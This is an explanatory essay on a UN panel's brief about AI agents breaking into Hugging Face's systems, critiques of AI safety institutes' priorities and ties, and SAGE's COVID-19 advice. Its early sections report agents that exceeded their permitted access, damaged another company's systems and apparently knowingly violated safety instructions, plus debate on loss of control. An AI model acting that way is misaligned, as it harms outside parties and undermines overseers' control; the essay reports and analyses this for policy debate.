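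The Panel gives no probability or date for severe loss of control. Some experts consider human extinction plausible and others dismiss it, and the Panel concludes that no reliable estimate exists. Betz recommends this kind of hedging, but the experts still had to decide how to phrase the doubt. They write that stopping the agents does not demonstrate that humans will keep control of more capable ones. They could have written, just as correctly, that the incident does not demonstrate that humans will lose control. The first version puts the burden of proof on people who think AI will remain controllable. The press release contains both halves of the thought, but its subheading contains only the first.

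The Panel reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as "possible options for decision-makers". This goes further than reporting facts but stops short of making recommendations. The choice of industries still affects which options appear. Governments license operators in aviation and nuclear power because accidents can kill many people. If the experts had compared AI agents with ordinary business software, they would have found mostly contracts, voluntary standards and lawsuits. Their comparison makes sense if AI agents could do damage on a similar scale, which is one of the things people disagree about.

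The Panel's last choice was when to publish. OpenAI and two research firms released their technical findings on 26 August, as Forlini (2026) reported that day in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The Panel published its brief only 26 days later, during the General Assembly's High-Level Week, when world leaders gather in New York. It called the brief an "advance unedited version", the UN's label for documents its editors have not finished. Waiting would have allowed more checking, but the brief would have come out after the leaders had left. The Panel promises to post updates at the same link and list the earlier versions, so readers will be able to see what changes.

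### From the brief to the Security Council

The press release offers two explanations of the incident. Under the "default interpretation", somebody overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Under the second, which the Panel considers graver, today's training can give agents "goals of their own" and make them "knowingly violate safety instructions". The Panel did not repeat its note about shorthand for this explanation, although the note is more necessary for "knowingly" than for "try". It then concluded, "In simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling."

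This goes further than the text it is supposed to simplify. In the previous sentence, the Panel left open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them, but here it says that safeguarding is already failing. The first explanation also counts against this conclusion, because if OpenAI did not apply the usual precautions properly, the incident is weak evidence that they no longer work.

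The UN News report published by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) went further still, presenting a brief without recommendations as a call for action and changing "safeguarding" to "firewalls". The headline had some basis, because the press release quotes Panel member Qinghua Lu as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Both named press contacts work for the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and outsiders cannot tell whether a scientist or a press officer chose the word "unravelling".

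The Panel also suggested that AI safety may now be a question of "collective security" as well as corporate governance. At the UN, collective security means states acting together against threats to peace, which is the Security Council's responsibility. Although the Panel hedged the claim, it gave diplomats a reason to take AI safety to the Council instead of leaving it to companies.

Bengio addressed the Council two days later, at a meeting where executives from three leading AI companies also spoke, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The text, published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, covers much of the same ground as the brief:

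| Question | Brief | Press release | Bengio's speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close is the danger? | No estimate of probability or timing | No prediction, but safeguarding "is unravelling" | The dangers are "real and imminent" |
| Who or what is at fault? | Training can produce misaligned goals; companies chose the training | Overlooked security practices; training methods | Companies that chose to race one another |
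| What should governments do? | Consider options from other industries | Adapt safeguards and develop new ones, in one member's view | License frontier AI, require liability insurance and make developers prove safety |

Bengio told the Council that frontier AI should be licensed like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. The Panel had drawn on two of these industries for its options. The brief also notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. In his speech, Bengio turned this observation into a request for a shared reporting mechanism.

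Bengio had every right to campaign for these policies, and his speech does not mention the Panel. But a diplomat who received the brief on Monday and heard the Panel's co-chair speak on Wednesday could easily have taken the policies he proposed as the practical conclusion of the brief. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reported that he had already told AFP on 16 September, five days before the brief came out, that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms.

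At another UN event that month, Bengio came close to giving a probability, saying it is "almost certain" that some AIs will be able to get through our defences if AI capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). This does not strictly contradict the brief, because it depends on a condition. If "almost certain" means 95%, someone who gives the condition a 10% chance would put the danger from this route at 9.5%, and someone who gives it an 80% chance would put it at 76%. The Panel estimated neither number. However, "imminent" is a claim about timing, which the Panel had declined to make.

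### Was this incident the right place to start?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson all signed the July article on the Panel's independence. In October they asked why the Panel had started with this incident, and why it had treated the incident as a problem of AI agents. They suspected the incident was "a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct" that happened to involve an agent.

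The Panel can reply that the evidence was unusually direct. Besides both companies' disclosures, it had METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The visit was short and OpenAI controlled the access, but the Panel had more than a company's own account.

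METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. This makes it harder to dismiss the break-in as one company's bad luck, though how common such incidents are depends on the total number of agent runs.

The Panel has the better case on whether agents bring a new kind of risk, which is a question about evidence. A weak restriction may contain an ordinary program for years because the program does not search for gaps. The same weakness is much more dangerous when an agent is searching for it.

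Whether the subject deserved the first brief is mostly a question of values, because it requires weighing a rare but potentially enormous harm against common, smaller ones. The experts could have begun with harms that already affect many people, such as chatbots that give children dangerous advice. In July, Tucker and colleagues had already noted that the Panel's emphasis on frontier AI mirrors the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. They objected that the Panel had not explained how it ranked its topics, though they did not doubt these members' integrity.

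### Does the brief blame the model?

The critics' second objection is that the brief shifts blame from OpenAI to its software. They argue that the system did "exactly what it was built to do", because OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, which led to harmful shortcuts. They object to phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory stores software packages), and to a passage in which agents "willingly" risk getting no reward in order to benefit the group.

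The Panel answered part of this objection in its note about corporate choices, and Bengio answered more of it at the Security Council when he called the race between AI developers "the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves". Explaining how a machine failed does not excuse its maker, just as an engineer's account of how a bridge collapsed does not clear its builders of liability.

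An experiment could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could give the same agents similar tasks with clear, enforced rules and a legitimate way to finish. If the agents stopped breaking in, the test environment would be the likelier explanation. If they carried on, the Panel would have better evidence that training had produced a misaligned goal. Knowing which explanation is right matters a great deal for preventing another incident, but much less for deciding who is responsible, because OpenAI chose both the training and the environment.

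Tucker and colleagues also warn against reading the agents' written reasoning and messages as the thoughts of a humanlike mind. They describe such text as plausible output, given the training data and the input. Even if that is true, the text could still help to predict what an agent does next, and investigators can test this by comparing written plans with later actions. Such a comparison cannot provide evidence that an agent acted "willingly", so the critics are right to object to that word.

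Philosophers disagree about even the milder vocabulary. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, argues that AI agents have purposes, but that these come from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. On Shea's account, the phrase "goals of their own" in the press release is a mistake. The Panel may have meant only goals that nobody intended, and could have said so explicitly.

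### Technical fixes or liability

The third objection, from Tucker and colleagues, is that the Panel concentrates on technical controls and sidelines "tried-and-tested corporate liability", the rule that companies pay for the harm they cause. They argue that a government can act on corporate misconduct without accepting a contested story about catastrophe.

The Panel called civil liability "one established way to place some costs of unsafe activity on those responsible". It also listed difficulties, including proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one company to cover.

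The last difficulty is that a company can lose no more than it owns, which can leave it with too little financial reason to be careful. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets runs a project with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $1 billion. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, if any insurer would cover the risk. Bengio asked the Council to require such insurance, so the criticism that liability was neglected applies less to him than to the brief.

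Legal writers have since supported the Panel's caution. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for how their systems behave. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds important gaps in the law on AI agents, especially for model developers. This legal evidence weighs against calling liability tried and tested for this kind of harm.

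But the critics' broader argument still holds. OpenAI's agents damaged another company's systems, and a government can respond to that whatever it believes about extinction. How much it should also spend on precautions against much worse events is a question of values. Someone who worries most about irreversible harm will not be satisfied with compensation afterwards, while someone who doubts such harm will ever happen may prefer to make companies pay for the damage they do.

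### What outsiders cannot check

The Panel's reply is weakest on the critics' last objection, which is to the "structural opacity" of the Panel itself. A list of earlier versions shows readers how the wording changes after publication, but not how 40 experts arrived at the first version, whether any of them objected to the word "cheat", or who proposed the subject. Ahmed reported on the Panel's links to people who had financed OpenAI four days after the Panel published its assessment of an OpenAI failure, when readers had particular reason to want members' declarations of interest.

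The Panel could publish its records to settle whether a member objected or had a financial interest, which are questions of fact. How much to publish is partly a value judgement, because experts may speak less freely about a powerful company if they know it will read the minutes. In July, Tucker and colleagues asked for meeting summaries, submitted evidence and the Panel's responses to expert feedback. Summaries don't have to say who made each argument, so the Panel could explain why it chose this incident and this wording without exposing any member to pressure.

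## The charge that AI safety bodies promote one view of risk

The UN Panel's critics asked why its first brief was about a break-in by AI agents and not about harms that already affect many people. Other critics have asked much the same of the AI safety institutes and the research field around them. Four charges recur in this debate:

- Work on possible catastrophes crowds out work on present harms.
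- A small network of funders and researchers dominates the field.
- Talk of safety is a cover for censorship and regulation.
- Safety bodies serve the large AI companies.

Some of the people who make these charges want the institutes to test models for discrimination, while others consider such tests a form of censorship.

### Selecting questions and answering them

An institute can be biased in the questions it chooses or in the answers it gives. If it tests whether models help with weapons but never whether they discriminate by race, it favours one kind of risk, even if every result is correct. Its answers are biased if it rates a company's model leniently to keep the company's goodwill.

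A critic can count an institute's topics to see what it selects, but to call the selection biased, the critic must also argue that other topics deserve more attention, which is partly a question of values. Bias in the institute's findings is easier to define but harder to detect, because somebody has to repeat the test. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models for state narratives, it looked only for Chinese ones. That choice was narrow, but it is no reason to doubt CAISI's jailbreak results.

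An institute can also mislead people by publishing only some of its results. Suppose it gives a harmless model 40 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It should expect two false alarms, and the chance of at least one is about 87%. If it publishes only the alarming results, readers will think the model is dangerous, even though the institute ran every test properly. Readers therefore need to know how many tests it ran.

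### Catastrophes and present harms

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made the case about present harms in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in Science. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, which later became the AI Safety Institute. Lazar and Nelson noted that the big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They called AI safety's technical agenda inadequate and asked for a sociotechnical approach, which studies both an AI system and the people and institutions around it. They thought limiting the dangers of future AI also required this approach, so their argument does not depend on present harms being worse than future ones.

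At the time of the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, asked whether explicit deepfakes from an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman they threatened. Wang (2024) uses this example in *Contesting AI Safety* to argue that the word "safety" lets groups cooperate without agreeing on what it means. California's SB 1047 defined safety mainly as preventing mass casualties and huge financial losses, while a 2022 White House blueprint included protection from discrimination, so a model could be safe under one definition but not the other.

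Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, go much further in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper presented by Gebru's institute, DAIR. "TESCREAL" stands for seven overlapping ideologies, including effective altruism, which uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's distant future. Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build human-level AI through these ideologies to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that the movement to build such AI still holds many of the eugenicists' prejudices, and that the systems it produces harm marginalised groups.

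The history of an idea may help to explain why its supporters notice some dangers and miss others, but it cannot show that a danger is imaginary. For example, a tester's philosophy does not affect whether a model helps a novice to make a weapon.

If concern about catastrophes were crowding out concern about present harms, research on present harms should lose papers, money or official attention as safety research grows. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, and overtook papers on AI ethics. But ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, and their share rose from 4.6% to 6.0%, although it fell to 4.2% at the general machine-learning and language conferences. Overall, there is little sign that safety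 research displaced ethics research.

The two fields also work differently:

| Share of papers | Safety (2,182 papers) | Ethics (4,226 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Rely on automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |

The gap in the first row partly results from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics papers as research on harms to people and groups, and did not count catastrophic risk alone as a harm to people. A paper on preventing a deadly pandemic could therefore fall outside the 11.3%. The differences in method are harder to dismiss, and they support Lazar and Nelson's complaint that safety researchers study models and largely ignore the people who use them.

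Silva and Oduro also looked for work on racial harm. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro had classified most work on social bias as ethics, so they checked separately how authors described the problem. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety.

They found that only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Almost three-quarters were about interpreting how models work, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Some of this work may help to prevent a catastrophe, but much of it would be useful anyway. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, also disputes the common idea that safety research is mainly about existential risk. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), however,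 finds that people often define the field as only or mainly about catastrophes. Researchers may define their field by the aim of preventing catastrophes even if they spend most of their time on ordinary engineering.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences with 1,780 safety papers, including some from AISI. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk. The most common kind in the safety papers was faulty design and evaluation, such as poor modelling choices and unreliable benchmarks. Researchers in both fields worried about opaque models and weak governance. The language of the safety papers had also moved closer to that of the ethics papers, though AI writing tools may account for some of this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh published their data, so a critic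 could count AISI's papers separately.

The institutes' official agendas are narrower than this research. CAISI's instructions name cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and ministers have told AISI not to focus on bias. The charge of crowding out is therefore stronger against the institutes than against the field, and critics can quote these instructions as proof of the narrow selection.

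The international reports are easier to defend against this charge. Roytburg and Miller, two computer scientists whose study of research networks is discussed below, accuse such reports of largely neglecting bias and fairness. They cite the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which did cover bias. Their criticism better fits the 2026 edition, which dropped the subject. The UN Panel has since written about children, manipulation and the power of large companies.

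The main argument for putting catastrophes first is how bad they would be. Silva and Oduro quote a blunt version from Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute: "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". But deciding how to spend more money also requires an estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a billion people. A research programme would save 1,000 lives on average if it reduced the probability of the catastrophe by one in a million, but only ten if it reduced it by one in 100 million. If a government could save 100 lives by spending the same money on finding errors in medical software, the best choice would depend on which reduction is realistic, and no experiment can measure such small changes in the probability of an event that has never happened.

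*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) questions whether the two kinds of harm are separate. It draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction between a decisive catastrophe, such as an AI takeover, and an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it fails. Lost jobs and growing inequality could contribute to an accumulative catastrophe, so even someone who cares only about catastrophes has a reason to study these harms, though the likelihood of such a collapse is no easier to estimate.

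Events in 2026 supported some of the earlier warnings, most visibly the break-in at Hugging Face. The subject is now harder to dismiss as science fiction, but one incident is not enough to decide how much attention a possible, much larger disaster deserves compared with discrimination.

### A small network

In 2022, Gebru argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* that effective altruism was driving the research agenda in AI. In a later academic study, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the community around these ideas through its online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student may discover AI safety on a forum, get advice and a fellowship from people in the same circle, and then take a job at a company or institute that employs others from it. Navaie summarises the researchers' main concerns as being that the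 community relies heavily on trust and reputation, has a large influence on policy for its size, and may think too much alike.

The American institute faced this charge almost as soon as it opened. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff at NIST, the institute's parent agency, were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with ties to effective altruism. The staff feared these ties could compromise the institute's objectivity. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources and named none of the staff.

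Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the choice of Christiano. The president had ordered the institute to work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for this. He also said he understood why NIST's scientists were nervous, because the agency was used to careful measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks.

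Christiano got the job, but NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named four other new leaders, including Rob Reich, a political philosopher, and Mark Latonero, an expert on technology and human rights. One appointment out of five is weak evidence that a single movement had taken over the institute. A count of all its staff by training and previous employer would be better evidence, but nobody appears to have published one for either the American or the British institute.

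The funding records are also incomplete. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, names four funders: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), CAIF, SFF and AISI itself. The list suggests that newcomers have few places to apply, though an introductory guide is not a survey. It also shows that the British state is now one of the field's funders, so AISI helps decide what outside researchers study as well as what its own staff test.

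Taxpayers fund the institutes themselves, and NIST was due to receive up to $10 million to set up the American one. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties complained that NIST had not been open about its plans for research grants. One possible recipient was the RAND Corporation, a think tank with links to effective altruism. An open competition would have answered part of the complaint, because other research groups could have applied.

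The best data on the wider network come from Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, kept the 6,442 about safety or ethics, and mapped who had written papers together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. Following co-author links from a safety researcher, they could reach only 16.9% of ethics researchers in five steps, compared with 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels had been random.

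The barrier between the two fields is real, but they overlap. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had published work that matched keywords from both fields. Ethics researchers, like safety researchers, collaborated mostly within their own field, which accounted for 68.2% of their collaborations, compared with 73.5% for safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller found that 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure was 53% when they shuffled the field labels, so most of this concentration comes from the general pattern of who writes with whom.

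The usual reply is that few people have the necessary skills. An institute that tests models for dangerous abilities needs people who have worked with such models, and many of them know one another. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology conference paper from August 2026, gives a more positive account of these overlaps. It studies safety experiments, collaboration networks and job advertisements, and describes AI safety as a "space between fields", where people with mixed careers connect universities, companies, non-profits and governments. It treats the field's ambiguities as productive rather than as signs of immaturity or deception.

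Scarcity explains why the same names recur, but people with similar training may still overlook the same things. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) finds that fellowships have trained junior safety researchers well but reflect the field's "methodological insularity". It suggests adding fellowship places for people who study how humans use AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar point about researchers who built their own intellectual world outside the universities, escaping some of academia's bad habits but perhaps losing some of its strengths.

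None of these studies tests whether members of the network give different answers from other people. An institute could find out by giving the same test records to two teams, one inside the network and one outside it, and comparing their conclusions. If the teams agreed, critics could still object to the choice of tests, but they would have less reason to distrust the results.

### Censorship and the new names

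The charge that safety is a cover for censorship and regulation has had the most powerful supporters. When Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute in June 2025, he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

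The charge is serious because an agency that decides which AI outputs are harmful may influence what millions of people read. Even when its advice is officially voluntary, it can be hard for a company to refuse, because the company may want government contracts or fear new laws. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* reports a version of this argument from Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund. He accused people who care about diversity of deliberately confusing the representation of minorities in AI images with threats to civilisation. On this view, because everybody supports "safety", using the word helps to advance policies that many people oppose.

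Lutnick's statement gave no example that would prove the charge against the institute, such as lawful speech that a company removed under pressure or a test result that officials distorted to justify a rule. The institute had no power to compel companies, so its standards could not limit innovators the way a law would.

Lutnick's new instructions gave CAISI six tasks. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks to national security, and FedScoop judged its main role to be "more or less the same". But he also told it to assess international competition in AI and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Lutnick had accused the old institute of being a cover for regulation, but he gave the new one a policy position to defend, because an institute cannot determine by measurement whether a foreign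 law is unnecessary.

Carvao (2025) sees the name change as a shift away from a vision of AI governance focused on reducing long-term risks and keeping developers accountable, and towards one focused on innovation, speed and competitiveness. FedScoop and Carvao could both be right, because staff can run the same tests even if the government wants the results for a different purpose.

In Britain, ministers changed the scope more clearly while denying that they had changed the work. When the institute opened in 2023, its goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. In February 2025, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Other programmes in his department would deal with bias, while the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such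 as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle also kept possible dangers from the models themselves on the institute's agenda, citing the International AI Safety Report.

The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). A ministerial statement on the AI Security Institute likewise said that the new name reflected priorities its staff had "always focussed on". Either these accounts are right and the broad goal of 2023 never described the institute's real work, or ministers narrowed that work in 2025.

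Either way, politicians set the priorities. Kyle's scientific reason for studying security risks was that the relevant AI capabilities had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. That increase was not evidence that bias had become less harmful, and he did not claim it was. He also wrote that the change would match "public expectations", which is a political reason. Ranking weapons above discrimination depends on which harms the government most wants to prevent and which part of government it wants to do the work.

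This also applies to the earlier priorities, which other ministers had chosen, and it does not make either set wrong. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) found similar differences between countries. China defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security, whereas Western governments start from rights and democratic values. Elected politicians can reasonably make such choices, and voters can object to them. But if a minister can change an institute's agenda in a speech, the institute cannot present that agenda as required by science alone. Its individual results should not change with the agenda, so a test of hacking ability should give the same result under either name.

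The two renamings also expose the institutes to accusations of censorship if they test for bias and of neglecting present harms if they stop. No choice of topics would satisfy both groups of critics, so an institute cannot appear neutral by changing which topics it covers.

### Institutes and the companies they test

Gebru and Torres also claim that people building advanced AI use the language of safety "to evade accountability". A company that warns about a future superintelligence can appear responsible while customers and workers complain about its current products. Ahmed and colleagues' study appears in a special issue of the journal First Monday. According to Tech Policy Press, the issue's editors write that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" appear to limit what mainstream computer scientists can publish.

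The charge against a government institute is that companies get something in return for the access they give it. Good evidence would be that an institute softened or delayed a finding at a company's request, or that companies that cooperate show a pattern of milder results. Most of the public evidence is of friendly relationships, which is weaker. Computer Weekly reported that the British government announced its institute's new name together with a partnership with Anthropic. The ministerial statement said that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the US government.

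Companies also comment on the international reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* thanks 18 reviewers from industry, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It also thanks 30 civil society organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose associate director was among those alarmed by AISI's decision to drop bias as a topic. The writers decided the final text, so the list shows who could comment but not whose arguments the writers accepted. Readers could check this if the report published the review comments and replies, as the climate panel does.

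Some evidence counts against the charge. AISI reported that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, which no developer would choose to advertise. If critics treat a mild finding as a favour to the company and a harsh one as publicity that makes its model look powerful, no result could disprove the charge. Critics who want to test it should say in advance what they would expect an independent institute to publish.

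Bias is more likely to show in the choice of what to publish. CAISI's public focus on Chinese models spares American companies some scrutiny, but the president's instructions explain that focus without any favouritism towards a company. Outsiders could judge better if CAISI published a list of all the models it had tested, with the dates and the reasons for withholding any results.

CAISI has become harder to study. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November, its staff were reporting to the White House, it had no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Without published research, nobody outside the government can check whether its findings favour the companies, the White House or neither.

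## "Following the science" in the COVID-19 pandemic

CAISI's silence has a precedent in Britain. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers told the public they were "following the science" but would not publish the advice or name the scientists who gave it. The government later released the minutes of the scientists' meetings, and a public inquiry questioned advisers and politicians under oath, so anyone can now compare what the scientists advised with what ministers did and how they explained it.

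### How SAGE worked

The advice came from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which has no permanent members and meets only during a crisis. Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, called its first meeting on the virus for 22 January 2020. He chaired the group with Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. SAGE had met 105 times by February 2022, with contributions from more than 350 scientists, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions.

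Officials in the Cabinet Office set most of SAGE's questions. Some were too detailed for the evidence and others too vague, and departments often took urgent requests directly to SAGE's subgroups. The most influential subgroup, SPI-M-O, modelled the epidemic. Teams from several universities made separate estimates, SPI-M-O compared them and agreed a statement, and SAGE discussed it alongside other evidence. Civil servants then wrote minutes that gave a single consensus view, and Vallance and Whitty signed them off and briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson. The other scientists rarely learned what happened to their advice, which one subgroup chairman said "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

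SAGE reported a consensus because a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had asked for unified advice. Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, defended this approach because he thought a prime minister who heard conflicting opinions would ask which expert to believe and end up relying on one person. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, objected that a single view gave ministers too few options and hid minority opinions.

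Reaching consensus also took time. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, put the delay at two days at most. But in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London pointed out that his group had published an estimate of the virus's fatality rate on 11 February 2020, but SPI-M-O did not report one until after 1 March. Medley seems to have counted the time it took to agree a statement, and Ferguson the wait for other teams to produce comparable figures.

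SAGE had traditionally kept its minutes secret until a crisis was over. Vallance pressed for earlier publication, and the government released the first papers on 20 March. It released the names of participants who had agreed to be named on 4 May, and all the minutes on 29 May. After that, minutes usually appeared within two weeks, but the *SAGE 57 minutes* (2020), from a meeting on 17 September, came out on 30 October.

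### The first lockdown

In early March 2020 the government wanted to slow the epidemic enough for hospitals to cope, and SAGE advised on how to do this. SAGE's modellers spent little time considering a full lockdown. One of them, John Edmunds, told the Inquiry that it was not clear to him "that such radical measures were politically acceptable". Southwood's working party on BSE had made a similar guess about what a ministry would accept.

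SAGE's minutes of 13 March record unanimous agreement that completely suppressing the virus would lead to a second peak. It was already clear by then that Britain had several times more cases than SAGE had thought. On 16 March SAGE advised the government to introduce further social distancing as soon as possible. A second wave did come after the first lockdown, but this did not show that the lockdown was a mistake, because it gave ministers time to expand testing and develop treatments.

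SAGE suggested in its minutes of 16 March that cases were doubling every five or six days. Ferguson later estimated that they had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days. Cases that double every *d* days multiply by 2^(7/*d*) in a week. A week's delay would therefore multiply cases by 2.2 to 2.6 on SAGE's estimate and by 3.2 to 3.7 on Ferguson's.

Johnson asked people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. From 17 March to 17 April, the government used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of its 30 press conferences.

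"Following the science" was a fairly accurate description of the early policy. According to *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy*, it was "highly consistent" with what the government's own scientists advised, although ministers ignored many other sources. The BBC reported that Vallance later admitted the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could control the first wave precisely with milder measures. But advisers also limited their work to what they thought ministers would accept, while ministers said they were following the advice. Neither group took clear responsibility for ruling out an earlier lockdown.

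In *SAGE advice and political decision-making*, the sociologist Robert Evans (2021) uses the minutes to argue that the delay also arose because scientists and politicians both wanted stronger evidence than anyone could have collected in time. He concludes that advisory bodies should rely more on expert judgement when data are scarce. Ferguson's early fatality estimate supports this, since a committee more willing to trust one team's judgement could have used it sooner, but such a committee could also have acted sooner on a mistaken estimate. The minutes also left out most disagreements, so they cannot show how many scientists were already willing to act on weaker evidence.

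The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. It wrote in its executive summary that modelling had "established" that this would have cut deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%, or about 23,000.

The estimate came from a paper by Ferguson's colleagues at Imperial. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the way the Inquiry had presented it. Humpherson, who heads the Office, warned in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that readers could misunderstand what the 23,000 referred to. The summary did not explain that the modellers had allowed for voluntary restrictions in the week before a compulsory lockdown. Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was "too definitive", and noted that the full report had said only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had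 this effect.

*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of lockdowns, accused the Inquiry of presenting speculation as fact. They were right about the summary's wording, but the case for acting earlier does not depend on the exact number, because cases at least doubled during the lost week under every plausible doubling time.

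### The short lockdown that Johnson rejected

By September 2020 cases were rising again, and SAGE was considering a "circuit breaker", a planned lockdown of about two weeks. On 20 September Johnson heard from scientists who disagreed about what to do. *Written Statement of Boris Johnson* (Johnson, 2023) gives the meeting's question as "Should the Government intervene now and if so, how?" Edmunds attended, as did Heneghan, the Oxford epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta and Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell.

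SAGE met the next day. It put a circuit breaker at the top of a short list of measures that ministers should consider introducing immediately, and warned that the consequences of not acting would be catastrophic. One of its papers estimated that a two-week circuit breaker could set the epidemic back by about four weeks. According to the paper, the evidence on the benefits and harms of such measures was generally weak, but the situation was too urgent to wait for better evidence. As in Rudner's argument, the scientists accepted weaker evidence because they thought failing to act when action was needed would be the worse mistake.

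SAGE knew that its proposals would damage the economy, but estimating the damage was outside its remit. The Treasury had that job and did it badly. A briefing for the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, called a circuit breaker "catastrophic" for the economy and advised him to "push back strongly", but did not estimate the economic cost of letting infections rise. In terms of the warning formula, SAGE described the harm of a missed danger, the Treasury described the harm of a false alarm, and nobody compared the two for Johnson. In October he was still asking to see "some SERIOUS economic analysis".

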